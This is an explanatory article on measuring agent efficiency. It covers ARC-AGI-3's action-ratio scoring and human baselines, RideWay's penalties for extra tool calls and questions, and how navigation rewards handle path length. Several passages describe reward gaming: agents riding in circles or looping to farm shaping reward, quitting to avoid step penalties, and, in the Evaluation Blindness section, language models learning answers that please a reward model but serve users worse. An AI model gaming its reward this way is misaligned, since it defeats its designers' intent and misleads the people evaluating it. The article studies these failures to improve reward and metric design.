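| Up to 2 per second | 8.38 W | 140 s | 1,155 J | 7 of 10 | 1,650 J |
| Adjusted | 8.86 W | 126 s | 1,114 J | 8 of 10 | 1,393 J |

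The slowest detector drew the least power but used the most energy because its missions lasted longer. In a separate test, where the robot stood still for 60 s with each method, adjusting the rate used 438 J, compared with 485 J for the fastest detector. Lower power saves energy when the duration is fixed, but in a real search the duration depends on how well the robot performs.

Two other studies also found that drawing less power doesn't always save energy, because the task can take longer. Albonico, Wortmann and Malavolta (2026), in *Tuning ROS 2 for Energy-Efficient Navigation*, tried different settings for the software that maps obstacles around a simulated warehouse robot. In the smaller warehouse, all but two of the alternatives drew less power than the default settings, but the robot moved more slowly, which was the main reason only one alternative used less energy over the whole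 trip. *EAAE* (2026) tested drones exploring unknown spaces. In the simpler of two environments, a competing method drew slightly less power than the paper's own but used more energy because it took longer.

The first two studies measured only the computer's energy use. Albonico and colleagues' robot was simulated, so it had no real motors, and Basit and Shafique recorded the power of the onboard computer but not of the wheels. Their totals can't show which method would drain a robot's battery fastest.

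Dividing by completed missions also changes the ranking in Basit and Shafique's results. The adjusted detector used more energy per mission than the one limited to 5 per second, but less per completed mission. This advantage depends on a single extra success. With seven completed missions instead of eight, the adjusted detector would have used about 1,591 J per completed mission, more than the 5-per-second detector.

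## Counting actions against a human baseline

Evaluators can set a baseline for a task by having people do it and counting their actions. This works even when nobody can calculate the minimum, such as the fewest actions a newcomer needs to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, or the fewest questions a good dispatcher needs to ask before booking a taxi. The best-known example of this method is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 to test how efficiently AI systems learn.

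The games are turn-based and played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, a player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Players get no instructions and have to work out what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, which they must finish in order. They use some actions to discover how the game works and the rest to carry out a plan. The human count includes both, so a player who starts out knowing nothing can match it, whereas a robot that has to search usually can't match SPL's shortest path.

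### From levels to a final score

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* defines the score for a completed level as

level score = (h / a)²,

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI took. An unfinished level scores 0. The measure is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, and the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the games, names SPL as its inspiration.

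An AI that uses fewer actions than the baseline can score more than 1 on a level, up to a cap of 1.15. (The formula in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.15² = 1.32, but the paper's text and the online rules both give 1.15 as the highest level score.)

The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. For example, an AI might complete the first four levels of a five-level game and use twice as many actions as the baseline on two of them.

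| Level | Weight | h / a | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | not completed | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The game score is 4.75 / 15 = 31.7%. Without squaring it would be 6.5 / 15 = 43.3%, and a score for completion alone would be 10 / 15 = 66.7%. The unfinished level therefore lowers the score by 33.3 percentage points, the extra actions by 23.3, and squaring by a further 11.7.

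A second cap limits each game's score to the completed levels' share of the total weight, here 66.7%. Without it, an AI that beat the baseline on the first four levels could score 76.7% without finishing the game. The final result is the plain average over all games.

Later levels get more weight because the first one is a tutorial, which an AI can sometimes finish by luck. The public games have between six and ten levels, so the last level makes up less of the score than in the example, from 29% in a six-level game to 18% in a ten-level one.

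ARC Prize compares actions level by level because levels vary in length. In one game, the sixth level takes about 50 actions and the first takes fewer than five. If evaluators added up the actions for the whole game, a player could waste several on the first level with almost no effect on the score.

### What squaring changes

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper justifies squaring the ratio by saying that the plain ratio is too generous. An AI that takes twice as many actions as people would still get half the credit, which makes it hard to tell nearly human play from much less efficient play. Squaring cuts that credit to a quarter.

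Squaring never changes which of two AIs scores higher on a single level, but it can change which has the higher average across levels. Suppose agent A finishes all five levels of a game with twice the human number of actions, while agent B matches the human number on the first three levels and gets no further. A leads by 50% to 40% without squaring, but B leads by 40% to 25% with it. Any exponent above about 1.3 puts B ahead, and the paper gives no reason for choosing 2 over 1.2. Anyone who needs the job done would prefer A, although B is arguably the better learner on the levels it finishes.

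Squaring also favours uneven play. On two levels with equal weight, ratios of 1.0 and 0.2 average 0.6, the same as ratios of 0.6 and 0.6. After squaring, the first pair averages 0.52 and the second 0.36.

The first AI scores were below 1% mostly because the models completed so few levels. Squaring can reduce a score by at most a factor of five. To save money, ARC Prize stops an AI once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so every completed level has a ratio of at least 0.2. Without squaring, the best score at launch, 0.50% in the revised paper, would have been at most 2.5%. By comparison, an AI that matches people on the first level of a six-level game and fails the rest scores 4.8% on that game.

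The cut-off itself may be more of a problem, because an AI has to finish each level to reach the next one. The paper calls the cut-off's effect on scores negligible, since a level that takes more than five times the human count would earn less than 4% anyway, but this leaves out the points lost on later levels. Suppose an AI needs six times the human count on level 2 of a five-level game and would match people on all the others. It would score 87% without a cut-off and 7% if the run ends at the cut-off, as the paper's wording implies. This probably made little difference to the launch models, but it could matter for an AI that is slow to understand a game and then plays it well.

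### Which human sets the baseline

The Foundation tested each game on about ten members of the public in San Francisco who had not played it before. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. A game could enter the final set only if at least two people had completed every level.

At launch, the baseline was the second-best player's action count. In April 2026, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* announced a change to the median player's count on each level, partly because luck could dominate a player's score when the baseline came from one unusually efficient run. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and the wrong choice ruled out the shortest solution however well they played afterwards.

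The other reason was the original cap of 1 on each level. A player could easily beat the baseline on every level but one and still score below 100%. ARC Prize therefore raised the cap to 1.15. In a five-level game where a player takes twice the human count on level 3 and comfortably beats the baseline elsewhere, the score rises from 85% to 97%. If the slow level is level 1, the score rises from 95% to 100%. ARC Prize still says a score of 100% means the AI matched or beat the median on every level, but this is no longer true under the new cap.

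ARC Prize reports that the two changes together raised scores by about half a point for both people and AI. The published scores of the launch models changed by less. The first column below comes from The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, and the second comes from the revised paper.

| Model | March 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
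| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok-4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

Opus overtook Gemini, although gaps this small are weak evidence about either model. The new rules can't have lowered GPT-5.4's score, because an easier baseline and a higher cap can only raise a score. The two sets of results must also differ in some other way.

ARC Prize calculates its "median human" only from players who completed the level. If their number is even, it uses the less efficient of the two in the middle. In its table for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) finished the game, with rates ranging from 2 out of 14 for one game to 10 out of 10 for another. The baseline therefore represents a typical successful player, and the typical participant would score well below 100%.

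It also means that the April change had no effect on some of the hardest levels. If only two or three people complete a level, the rule still selects the second-best. Only two or three people completed the last level in five of the 25 public games, and the last level carries the most weight.

The Decoder warned at launch that the human and AI figures were not on the same scale. The claim that humans solve 100% of the games means that at least two people finished each one, whereas the AI scores measure efficiency. ARC Prize argues that the baseline should reflect "typical proficient human performance", and a player who gives up has no action count to include. This is reasonable as long as readers don't take 100% to be the average person's score.

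### From under 1% to 99.9%

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous for a model so capable elsewhere.

OpenAI blamed part of this on the *harness*, the program that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and turned on compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's.

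ARC Prize already had an argument against special harnesses. A hand-built one had raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, so the skill seemed to come from the people who built the harness. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, argued that a general intelligence should need no such help because ordinary people don't. But this only partly answers OpenAI, because its two settings weren't specific to these games, and people also remember what they were thinking a move ago.

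By September, ARC Prize was reporting both kinds of result. Its Standard harness is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses each company's own features for managing memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs (rounded below to the nearest $100) for the 55 games ARC Prize uses to test commercial models.

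| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%. At the maximum setting with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The score can't show a lead that large because each level's score is capped at 1.15, so an AI that needs half as many actions as people gets the same level score as one that needs about 7% fewer.

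Once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do, according to ARC Prize. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to still distinguish people from machines after machines could finish the games. If the finding holds, these models' scores differ mainly because they complete different numbers of levels, and the efficiency term adds little to the ranking.

In later results, the leading model depends on the setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that results released by the Foundation on 4 December put GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%, respectively. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest Standard score, at 81.2%. The winner of a separate competition for open-source programs scored 72.56%. A press release about the runner-up, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt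 internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), confirms the date and puts the gap to first place at 1.40 points, but doesn't mention the commercial models.

With the adapter, the top scores are now too close to the limit to rank the models. The Standard scores still separate the models, though they partly measure how well a model takes notes.

### Thinking is free

ARC Prize counts only actions that affect the game. It doesn't count reasoning, calls to software tools or retries inside the model, and the game waits while the model thinks. Xu and colleagues' delivery robots did not get this pause, so pedestrians walked into them while the robots were deciding what to do.

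Because reasoning doesn't count as an action, an AI can replace actions with computation. In another test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote programs to navigate the maze, handle combat and predict the patrols. Trying a route in such a program uses none of the actions that trying it in the game would. The human players could plan ahead only in their heads, because they had no code interpreter or scratch pad. ARC Prize says that these results should count as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

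There is a good case for leaving thought out of the count. The number of actions measures how much experience of a new environment a player needs, and thinking longer before moving makes sense when a wrong move could break something. But the paper also says that action efficiency combines data, time, computing power and risk in a single number, and the costs of Astra's runs contradict that for computing power.

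A run cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, or $315 to $905 per game. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, plus the $5 bonus for finishing. If 42% of attempts succeed, as in the public games, a game finished by a person costs about $35. The run that scored 99.9% cost $342 per game, roughly ten times as much. The private games are harder, so the gap is probably smaller. Still, an AI can clearly use fewer actions than people while costing far more.

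With the Standard harness, the run without reasoning cost nearly twice as much as the run at the maximum reasoning setting and scored much lower. This may be because a confused player makes more moves, and each move requires another call to the model. ARC Prize shows cost beside the score on its leaderboard.

### Extra questions and extra tool calls

A count of actions can also combine actions that matter very differently to a user. If an AI books a taxi, the passenger notices every unnecessary question but may never notice an extra database search. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 language models on 58 ride-booking tasks in Chinese, with three attempts per task. The models talked to a simulated passenger and used 26 software tools to search for places, estimate journeys and make bookings.

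To get a reference, people did the same tasks with the same simulated passenger. Han and colleagues took the median number of tool calls and the median number of messages to the passenger, or *turns*. The reference ranged from 3 to 22 calls and from 3 to 23 turns, depending on the task. A successful attempt then scores

U = 0.884^(extra calls) × 0.783^(extra turns),

where only calls and turns above the reference count as extra. A failed attempt scores 0, and there is no bonus for beating the reference.

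To set the two penalties, Han and colleagues had annotators read pairs of successful attempts at the same task and choose the more efficient one. They fitted the penalties to 320 of these judgements with a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one attempt depends on the difference between the two attempts' total penalties. An extra turn weighed about twice as much as an extra call (2.01 times, with a 90% interval from 1.40 to 2.96).

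Three real attempts show how the penalties work. The scores follow from the formula.

| Task | What the agent did | Extra calls | Extra turns | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride to a McDonald's | Guessed five wrong places before using the given destination, and retried bookings | 18 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Airport pickup | Asked for the same address three times after the user had said to handle it | 1 | 7 | 0.16 |
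| Errands, then the airport | Asked for a flight number after being told to decide, and rebooked the first leg | 4 | 6 | 0.14 |

The first attempt has the lowest score, although its passenger had no extra messages to answer.

Unlike SPL or the ARC-AGI-3 formula, this score depends on the number of extra turns, not their ratio to the reference. Five extra turns multiply the score by 0.29 whether the task needs 3 turns or 23. A plain ratio would give 0.38 for the short task and 0.82 for the long one, and squaring the ratio would widen the gap, giving 0.14 and 0.67. A fixed penalty makes sense if five needless questions are equally annoying in both cases. But long tasks offer more chances for waste, so an agent that wastes a constant share of its turns will score lower on them.

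Han and colleagues tested the score on 14 tasks that they had not used to fit the penalties. It agreed with the annotators on 78.7% of 75 pairs. An equally weighted sum of the extra calls and turns agreed on 77.3%, so the fitted penalties hardly improved the predictions. The score agreed with the annotators on 90.6% of the pairs that differed in turns, but on only half of the 22 pairs that differed only in tool calls.

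People did have opinions about those pairs, and two annotators who judged nearly identical sets agreed 78.3% of the time. They could presumably see from the transcript whether an extra call had checked something useful, such as the travel time to another pickup point, or had repeated an earlier search. Counting calls doesn't distinguish these cases. Kim and colleagues have another model judge whether each tool result was necessary, which at least addresses this problem, although the answers depend on the judge.

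Some of the most successful models were not the most efficient. A model labelled "mimo" had the highest success rate, at 87.4%, but came tenth on efficiency. The comparison is a little uneven because the success rate covers all 58 tasks and the efficiency score only the 14 held-out ones. On those 14 tasks alone, GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off and Opus 4.6 both succeeded 88.1% of the time, but their efficiency on successful attempts differed by 11 points.

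RideWay excludes models with hidden reasoning because Han and colleagues could not compare that reasoning with visible calls and turns. Most of the preference labels came from one annotator, and passengers elsewhere may tolerate more or fewer questions. Han and colleagues warn that an efficiency score could push agents to skip a clarifying question even when answering it would help the user.

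## How a training reward includes or omits path quality

An efficiency score can lead an agent to skip a useful question only if designers train the agent on that score or use it to choose between trained agents. During training, the agent learns to maximize its reward. Some rewards seem to discourage detours but don't. A reward can also discourage detours without including a term for distance.

We can check this with the two robots whose goal is 10 m away. If each forward step covers 0.25 m and neither robot has to turn, the direct route takes 40 steps and the 30 m route takes 120. The table gives the total reward for each route under six reward designs. The discount factor γ reduces the value of later rewards.

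| Reward | Direct route | 30 m route | Cost of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 for success | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.00 |
| 2.5 for success, γ = 0.99 | 1.67 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 2.5 for success, γ = 0.999 | 2.40 | 2.22 | 0.18 |
| 2.5 for success, minus 0.01 per step | 2.10 | 1.30 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 for success, plus 1 per metre of progress | 12.50 | 12.50 | 0.00 |
| 2.5 × SPL | 2.50 | 0.83 | 1.67 |

### Success alone, and success discounted

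*Exercises 06*, a problem sheet from the Technical University of Munich, describes a robot in a maze that gets a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, an escape after 40 steps earns the same reward as one after 4,000. Training therefore gives the robot no reason to prefer either, and the route it learns depends largely on which successful routes it happened to find first. A step limit discourages only routes long enough to risk running out of time.

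Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives after n steps by γⁿ. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.61 after 50 steps and 0.37 after 100. At γ = 0.999, the values are 0.95 and 0.90. A designer who changes γ to make learning more stable also changes how much a detour reduces the discounted reward, perhaps without intending to.

Discounting reduces the reward as much for a turn on the spot as for a forward step, so it penalizes the spinning that SPL ignores. But it doesn't account for distance, energy or safety. If a route along a wall takes 40 steps and a safer one takes 41, the discounted reward is higher for the route along the wall.

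Discounting can also favour speed over reliability. Suppose one route takes 40 steps and works 70% of the time, while another takes 80 steps and always works. At γ = 0.99 the first has an expected value of 0.47 and the second 0.45, so the agent should take the riskier route. At γ = 0.999 the values are 0.67 and 0.92, so it should take the reliable one.

### A penalty for every step

A more direct way to discourage waste is to subtract a small amount for every action. With 2.5 for success and a penalty of 0.01 per step, 100 wasted steps cost 1.0, or 40% of the success reward. Chen and colleagues used the same penalty in their sound-search experiments but paid 10 for success, so there 100 wasted steps cost only 10% of it. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* used a penalty of just 0.001, which makes 100 wasted steps cost 0.1. (*Emergence of Maps in the Memories of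 Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) also discounts at γ = 0.99, so the penalty is not its only source of pressure.)

A step penalty has an awkward side effect, because an agent can avoid it by giving up. Suppose an agent expects an attempt to take 200 steps and to succeed with probability p. Without discounting, its expected total is

2.5p − 0.01 × 200 = 2.5p − 2.

Quitting at once earns about 0, so trying is worthwhile only if the agent's chance of success is above 80%. If failed attempts run to a 500-step limit, that threshold rises to 91%. Discounting makes trying even less worthwhile, because it shrinks the success reward more than the penalties, most of which come earlier. At γ = 0.99, even an agent that is certain to succeed should quit if the goal is more than about 125 steps away.

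Yokoyama and colleagues chose not to train with only a step penalty and a success reward from the start. They explain that an untrained agent almost never succeeds, so it can learn to quit before it discovers that reaching the goal earns a reward.

Designers also have to decide what counts as a step. In *Waypoint Models for Instruction-guided Navigation in Continuous Environments* (2021), each decision picks a point for the robot to drive to. A fixed penalty per decision would encourage the agent to pick the farthest reachable point in the direction of the goal. The paper instead uses a penalty of 0.05 for every 0.25 m to the chosen point, so a 10 m trip has a total penalty of 2.0 whether the agent makes ten decisions or forty. Because this penalty depends only on distance, it no longer accounts for time, and a slow turn between two points adds nothing to it.

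### Credit for getting closer

Designers often add credit for progress, so that the agent gets useful feedback long before its first success. If D is the walkable distance to the goal, a step from one position to the next earns

D(before) − D(after).

A step that brings the robot 0.25 m closer earns 0.25, and one that takes it 0.25 m farther away loses 0.25. The simulator computes D from its own map, so training can use this reward even if the robot has no map.

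It looks as if this should discourage detours, but without discounting it doesn't. Over a whole episode, every intermediate distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

D(start) − D(end).

Both robots start 10 m from the goal and reach it, so both earn a total reward of 10. The second robot loses reward whenever it moves away from the goal, but it regains all of it on the way back.

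A reward for moving towards a goal must be matched by a penalty for moving away from it. Klassen (2016) describes an experiment from 1998 in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. An agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for riding towards the goal but not penalized for riding away from it, so it rode in circles 20 to 50 m in radius around its starting point.

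Klassen also gives an example with a row of positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal at the right-hand end gives 100, and the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move to the right. A move right and a move back now give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent with unlimited time can collect more reward by going back and forth than by finishing. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every move to the left, the round trip gives −2, as it did before the bonus. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) state the general rule for the undiscounted case: the added reward must sum to zero around any loop.

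A robot can gain reward by walking in a loop even when the bonus for getting closer to the goal equals the penalty for getting farther away. Suppose it gains 0.25 for each step closer and loses 0.25 for each step farther away, regardless of how much the distance changes. Far from the goal, it could walk around an equilateral triangle, taking one step directly away and two slanting steps that each recover half the distance. It would finish where it started with a net reward of 0.25, minus any step penalties. Chen and colleagues describe their progress reward as 0.25 for getting closer and an equal penalty for getting farther away, which prevents this problem if every move changes the distance by the same amount.

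### The policy-invariance theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when designers can add reward without changing which policies are best. They start with a *potential* Φ, any function that gives each state a number. The added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem says that a policy is optimal with this added reward exactly when it is optimal without it.

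The reason is the same cancellation as before. Over an episode with states s₀, s₁, …, s_n, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

γⁿΦ(s_n) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is 0 wherever an episode can end, the total shaping reward is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so it adds the same amount to every policy's score. Klassen points out that this also preserves the ranking of nearly optimal policies.

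Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change, except rescaling the whole reward, can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about that environment.

The theorem means that potential-based shaping can neither add nor remove a preference for short routes. If the original reward doesn't distinguish a 10 m route from a 30 m one, the shaped reward won't either. Shaping can still help an agent find a good policy sooner. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the best total reward obtainable from each state, which would make learning easy, and that distance to the goal can be used to estimate it. In one test world, moves went in the intended direction about 80% of the time, so the potential was based on the distance divided by 0.8, roughly the number of moves the agent would need.

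The commonly used progress credit doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions. With Φ = −D, the theorem requires D(s) − γD(s′), but *DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) used D(s) − D(s′) with a discount of γ = 0.99. This lowers the reward by (1 − γ)D(s′), in effect an extra penalty on each step of 0.01 for every metre still left to the goal. At ten metres from the goal, the extra penalty is 0.10 per step, ten times the paper's explicit step penalty of 0.01.

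Because of discounting, an early detour reduces the progress credit more than a late one. On the direct 10 m route, the discounted credit is 8.28. If the robot walks 10 m in the wrong direction before turning back, the credit is 0.96. If it walks straight to the goal, overshoots by 10 m and returns, the credit is 6.44. The last two paths are both 30 m long and have the same SPL.

The other difference is that an agent keeps its credit even if it stops too early. A robot that stops halfway along a 10 m route earns 5, before discounting and step penalties, while one that stops at the start earns nothing. This helps to overcome the incentive to quit. Under the theorem's conditions, both robots would get the same total from shaping.

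### SPL as the terminal reward

Wijmans and colleagues included path length in the reward. Their agent received 2.5 × SPL at the end of an episode, along with progress credit and a penalty of 0.01 per step. If a robot takes 11 m to reach a goal 10 m away, the extra metre lowers the terminal reward by 0.23. If it has walked 30 m, one more metre lowers it by 0.03. The step penalty is 0.04 per metre at any distance, so beyond 25 m each extra metre reduces the reward more through the step penalty than through the SPL term.

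Their best agent reached the goal in 99.7% of validation episodes, with an SPL of 0.969. This result reflects the whole system, including 2.5 billion steps of training, so it doesn't show how much the SPL factor contributed. Yokoyama and colleagues trained a point-turn agent for only 150 million steps with no SPL factor in its reward, and its mean efficiency was still about 0.94. Step penalties and discounted progress credit were apparently enough to produce fairly direct routes.

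Partsey and colleagues trained their agent for 2.5 billion steps with a terminal reward of 2.5 for success, then for another 2.5 billion with a terminal reward of 2.5 × SPL. The length of the agent's route therefore affected the terminal reward only after the agent had learned to reach the goal.

### Fading out the progress credit

Yokoyama and colleagues instead wanted robots that could drive and turn at once to take the fastest route, even if it was slightly longer, so they dropped the SPL factor and gave a reward of 2.5 for any success. They compared two versions of this reward. One kept the progress credit throughout training. The other reduced it steadily to zero over the first 80 million of the 150 million steps, leaving only the step penalty and the success reward after that.

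| Agent | SCT, credit kept | SCT, credit faded | Success, credit kept | Success, credit faded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-turn | 65.8 | 66.0 | 94.2% | 94.0% |
| Unicycle, 6 actions | 82.2 | 88.9 | 93.2% | 98.8% |
| Unicycle, 15 actions | 81.4 | 86.0 | 94.4% | 95.8% |

Neither version had the SPL factor, so the improvement comes from fading the credit alone. For the six-action robot, about three quarters of the rise in SCT is due to the higher success rate. The robot also got faster, since its SCT rose from 90.4 to 93.7 on the episodes every agent solved.

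Yokoyama and colleagues think the fixed credit encourages short paths and the faded credit encourages fast ones. Short paths and fast paths are nearly the same for a robot that can only turn on the spot, which would explain why the point-turn agent barely changed.

The formula partly supports this, but only because of the discount. Suppose one route is 10 m long and takes 55 steps because the robot stops 7.5 m along it and spends 15 steps turning. Another is a 12.5 m curve that takes 50 steps and brings the robot closer to the goal at a steady rate. With γ = 0.99 and the credit, the shorter route is worth slightly more (9.04 against 9.02) because most of its progress comes early. Without the credit, the curved route is worth more (1.12 against 1.01) because it takes fewer steps.

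The measured paths fit this explanation less well. On the episodes that every agent solved, the six-action robot's SPL rose from 90.7 to 91.6, and the fifteen-action robot's stayed at 89.7. Both robots became faster without taking longer routes, so they probably spent less time pausing or turning in place. The explanation also doesn't account for the extra successes.

By the earlier calculation, an agent trained this way should give up on goals more than about 125 steps away once the credit is gone. This would rarely happen in this dataset, where most routes are between 2 and 12 m and 125 steps at full speed cover 31 m, but it could matter in a larger building.

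### Rewards for whole trajectories

Several systems from 2025 and 2026 score complete attempts and train with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). In GRPO, the agent attempts the same task several times, and training makes the actions from above-average attempts more likely. GRPO suits path quality because every attempt in a group has the same start and goal.

The reward in *ETP-R1* (2025), a system for following written directions, includes a version of SPL that uses the length of the described route instead of the length of the shortest path. A robot directed through the kitchen therefore isn't penalized for the extra distance. But the formula considers only length, so a robot that skips the kitchen and takes a shortcut isn't penalized either.

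The training reward in *Embodied-Navigator* (2026) combines success and SPL with a bonus for writing less reasoning text. ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, leaves reasoning text out of its action count.

In He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nipping the Drift in the Bud*, the reward for an attempt is

success × (2.0 + λ × SPL) − C × (distance left to the goal),

where λ and C are weights that the designers choose. Each attempt's score is then compared with the group average and divided by the group's standard deviation. That division has an odd consequence. If four attempts all end at the goal with SPLs of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96, the best one gets an adjusted score of 1.34. If their SPLs are 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the best one again gets 1.34. Once every attempt succeeds, a trivial difference in path length can have as much influence as a large one, and changing λ makes almost no difference.

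Li, Wan and colleagues, in *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation*, leave out the division because it can amplify noise when the attempts are similar. Their basic reward gives at most 1 for stopping at the goal and subtracts 0.25 times the ratio of excess path length to shortest path length. The 30 m route to a goal 10 m away would earn 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. They also adjust the weight of individual steps according to progress. To see what each part of the reward contributes, they trained versions of the agent with different parts and tested them on Room-to-Room directions in unfamiliar buildings.

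| Parts of the reward | Success rate | SPL | SPL ÷ success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 80.14% | 71.07% | 0.887 |
| Success and path length | 81.02% | 71.88% | 0.887 |
| Success and step progress | 81.29% | 71.93% | 0.885 |
| All three | 81.88% | 72.65% | 0.887 |

Mean efficiency stayed at 0.887 while SPL rose from 71.07% to 71.88%, so the extra successes can explain the whole rise, as with the 2021 Habitat winner. Li and colleagues instead take the rise as a sign that the length penalty encourages more compact routes.

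A different test did show a large gain in efficiency. Li and colleagues forced agents to begin with three bad moves, each time taking the action to which the agent gave the lowest probability. Before this training, the system still succeeded in 74.2% of episodes, with an SPL of 47.8%. The fully trained version succeeded in 75.4%, with an SPL of 62.7%. Mean efficiency therefore rose from 0.64 to 0.83. The agent had learned to recover from a bad start by a much shorter route, although this test doesn't separate the effect of the length penalty from the rest of the training.

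### When a shorter path means less exploring

A robot that doesn't know where its goal is may have to walk somewhere just to look, and a reward for short paths penalizes the extra distance. Wijmans and colleagues stress that any exploration rules out a perfect SPL.

If the two equally likely places in the earlier search are at the ends of two 10 m corridors, guessing gives an average walk of 20 m and, as before, an average SPL of 0.67. Suppose the robot could instead see which corridor is right from a window that adds a detour of x metres. The detour shortens the average walk if x is below 10 m, but its SPL is 10 / (10 + x), which is higher than 0.67 only if x is below 5 m. For detours between 5 and 10 m, training on SPL therefore teaches the robot to guess, even though the detour would shorten the average walk. A fixed penalty per metre wouldn't have this effect, because the average penalty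 is proportional to the average distance.

Li and colleagues' length penalty also applies to failed attempts. A robot that searches 30 m for a goal 10 m away and doesn't find it scores −0.5, while one that stops at the start scores 0. If every attempt in a group fails, the shortest ones can therefore score best. Li and colleagues also collect the tasks on which all eight attempts failed and train the agent on expert routes for them, because some instructions stay hard however often the agent tries them.

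He and colleagues use a reward that has no length term for failures, and they apply it only to tasks the agent can already do. The agent first makes one test run. If it reaches the goal without straying too far or stalling, training continues with GRPO. If it fails, the simulator returns it to the last point it reached correctly on the described route, and a planning program shows it how to continue from there.

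There is little direct evidence that training for short paths makes agents explore less. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, adding the length penalty raised the success rate slightly, whereas one would expect it to fall if the agent had stopped exploring too soon. Wijmans and colleagues retrained one of their SPL-trained agents with a reward for visiting new places, and it learned this faster than an agent starting from scratch, so training for short paths had not made it unable to explore. But the agent in the first study had written directions to follow, and the one in the second had originally trained with the coordinates of its goal. Neither experiment tested a robot that had to search for its goal while being trained to keep its path short.

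## Why an evaluation that repeats the reward's omission cannot reveal it

A designer who leaves path quality out of the reward can still find bad paths by measuring path quality after training. If the evaluation also leaves it out, the score can't reveal them. The two robots with a goal 10 m away would both earn the full reward for success and have a success rate of 100%, although one of them walks 30 m.

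### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The designer wants the robot to arrive and to take a good path.
2. The reward pays only for arrival.
3. Training doesn't protect a quality that earns no reward.
4. The evaluation records only arrival.

The conclusion that a perfect score is compatible with any path quality follows from premise 4 alone, because every policy that always arrives gets the same score. Premises 2 and 3 give a reason to expect bad paths, and premise 1 is why they count as a fault. If premise 3 is false, the robot may take good paths anyway, but the evaluation still can't show that it does.

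*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes the same problem in language models trained on human feedback. A separate reward model, fitted to people's judgements, scores each answer. If the language model learns to write answers that score well but serve users worse, the reward curve still looks good. Fresh human judgements would show the decline, but developers don't collect them during training, so they find out only after release. The paper presents this as a typical scenario, not a measured case.

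### What rewards for driving leave out

Driving is a good test of the first two premises because people want many things from a drive. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight: progress to the destination, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on the outside world. A reward that omits one of these does not penalize the car for neglecting it. For example, a car rewarded for progress but not for comfort may learn to accelerate and brake sharply.

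Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning and examined ten closely. Nine of those gave enough information to compare the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashed the higher total.

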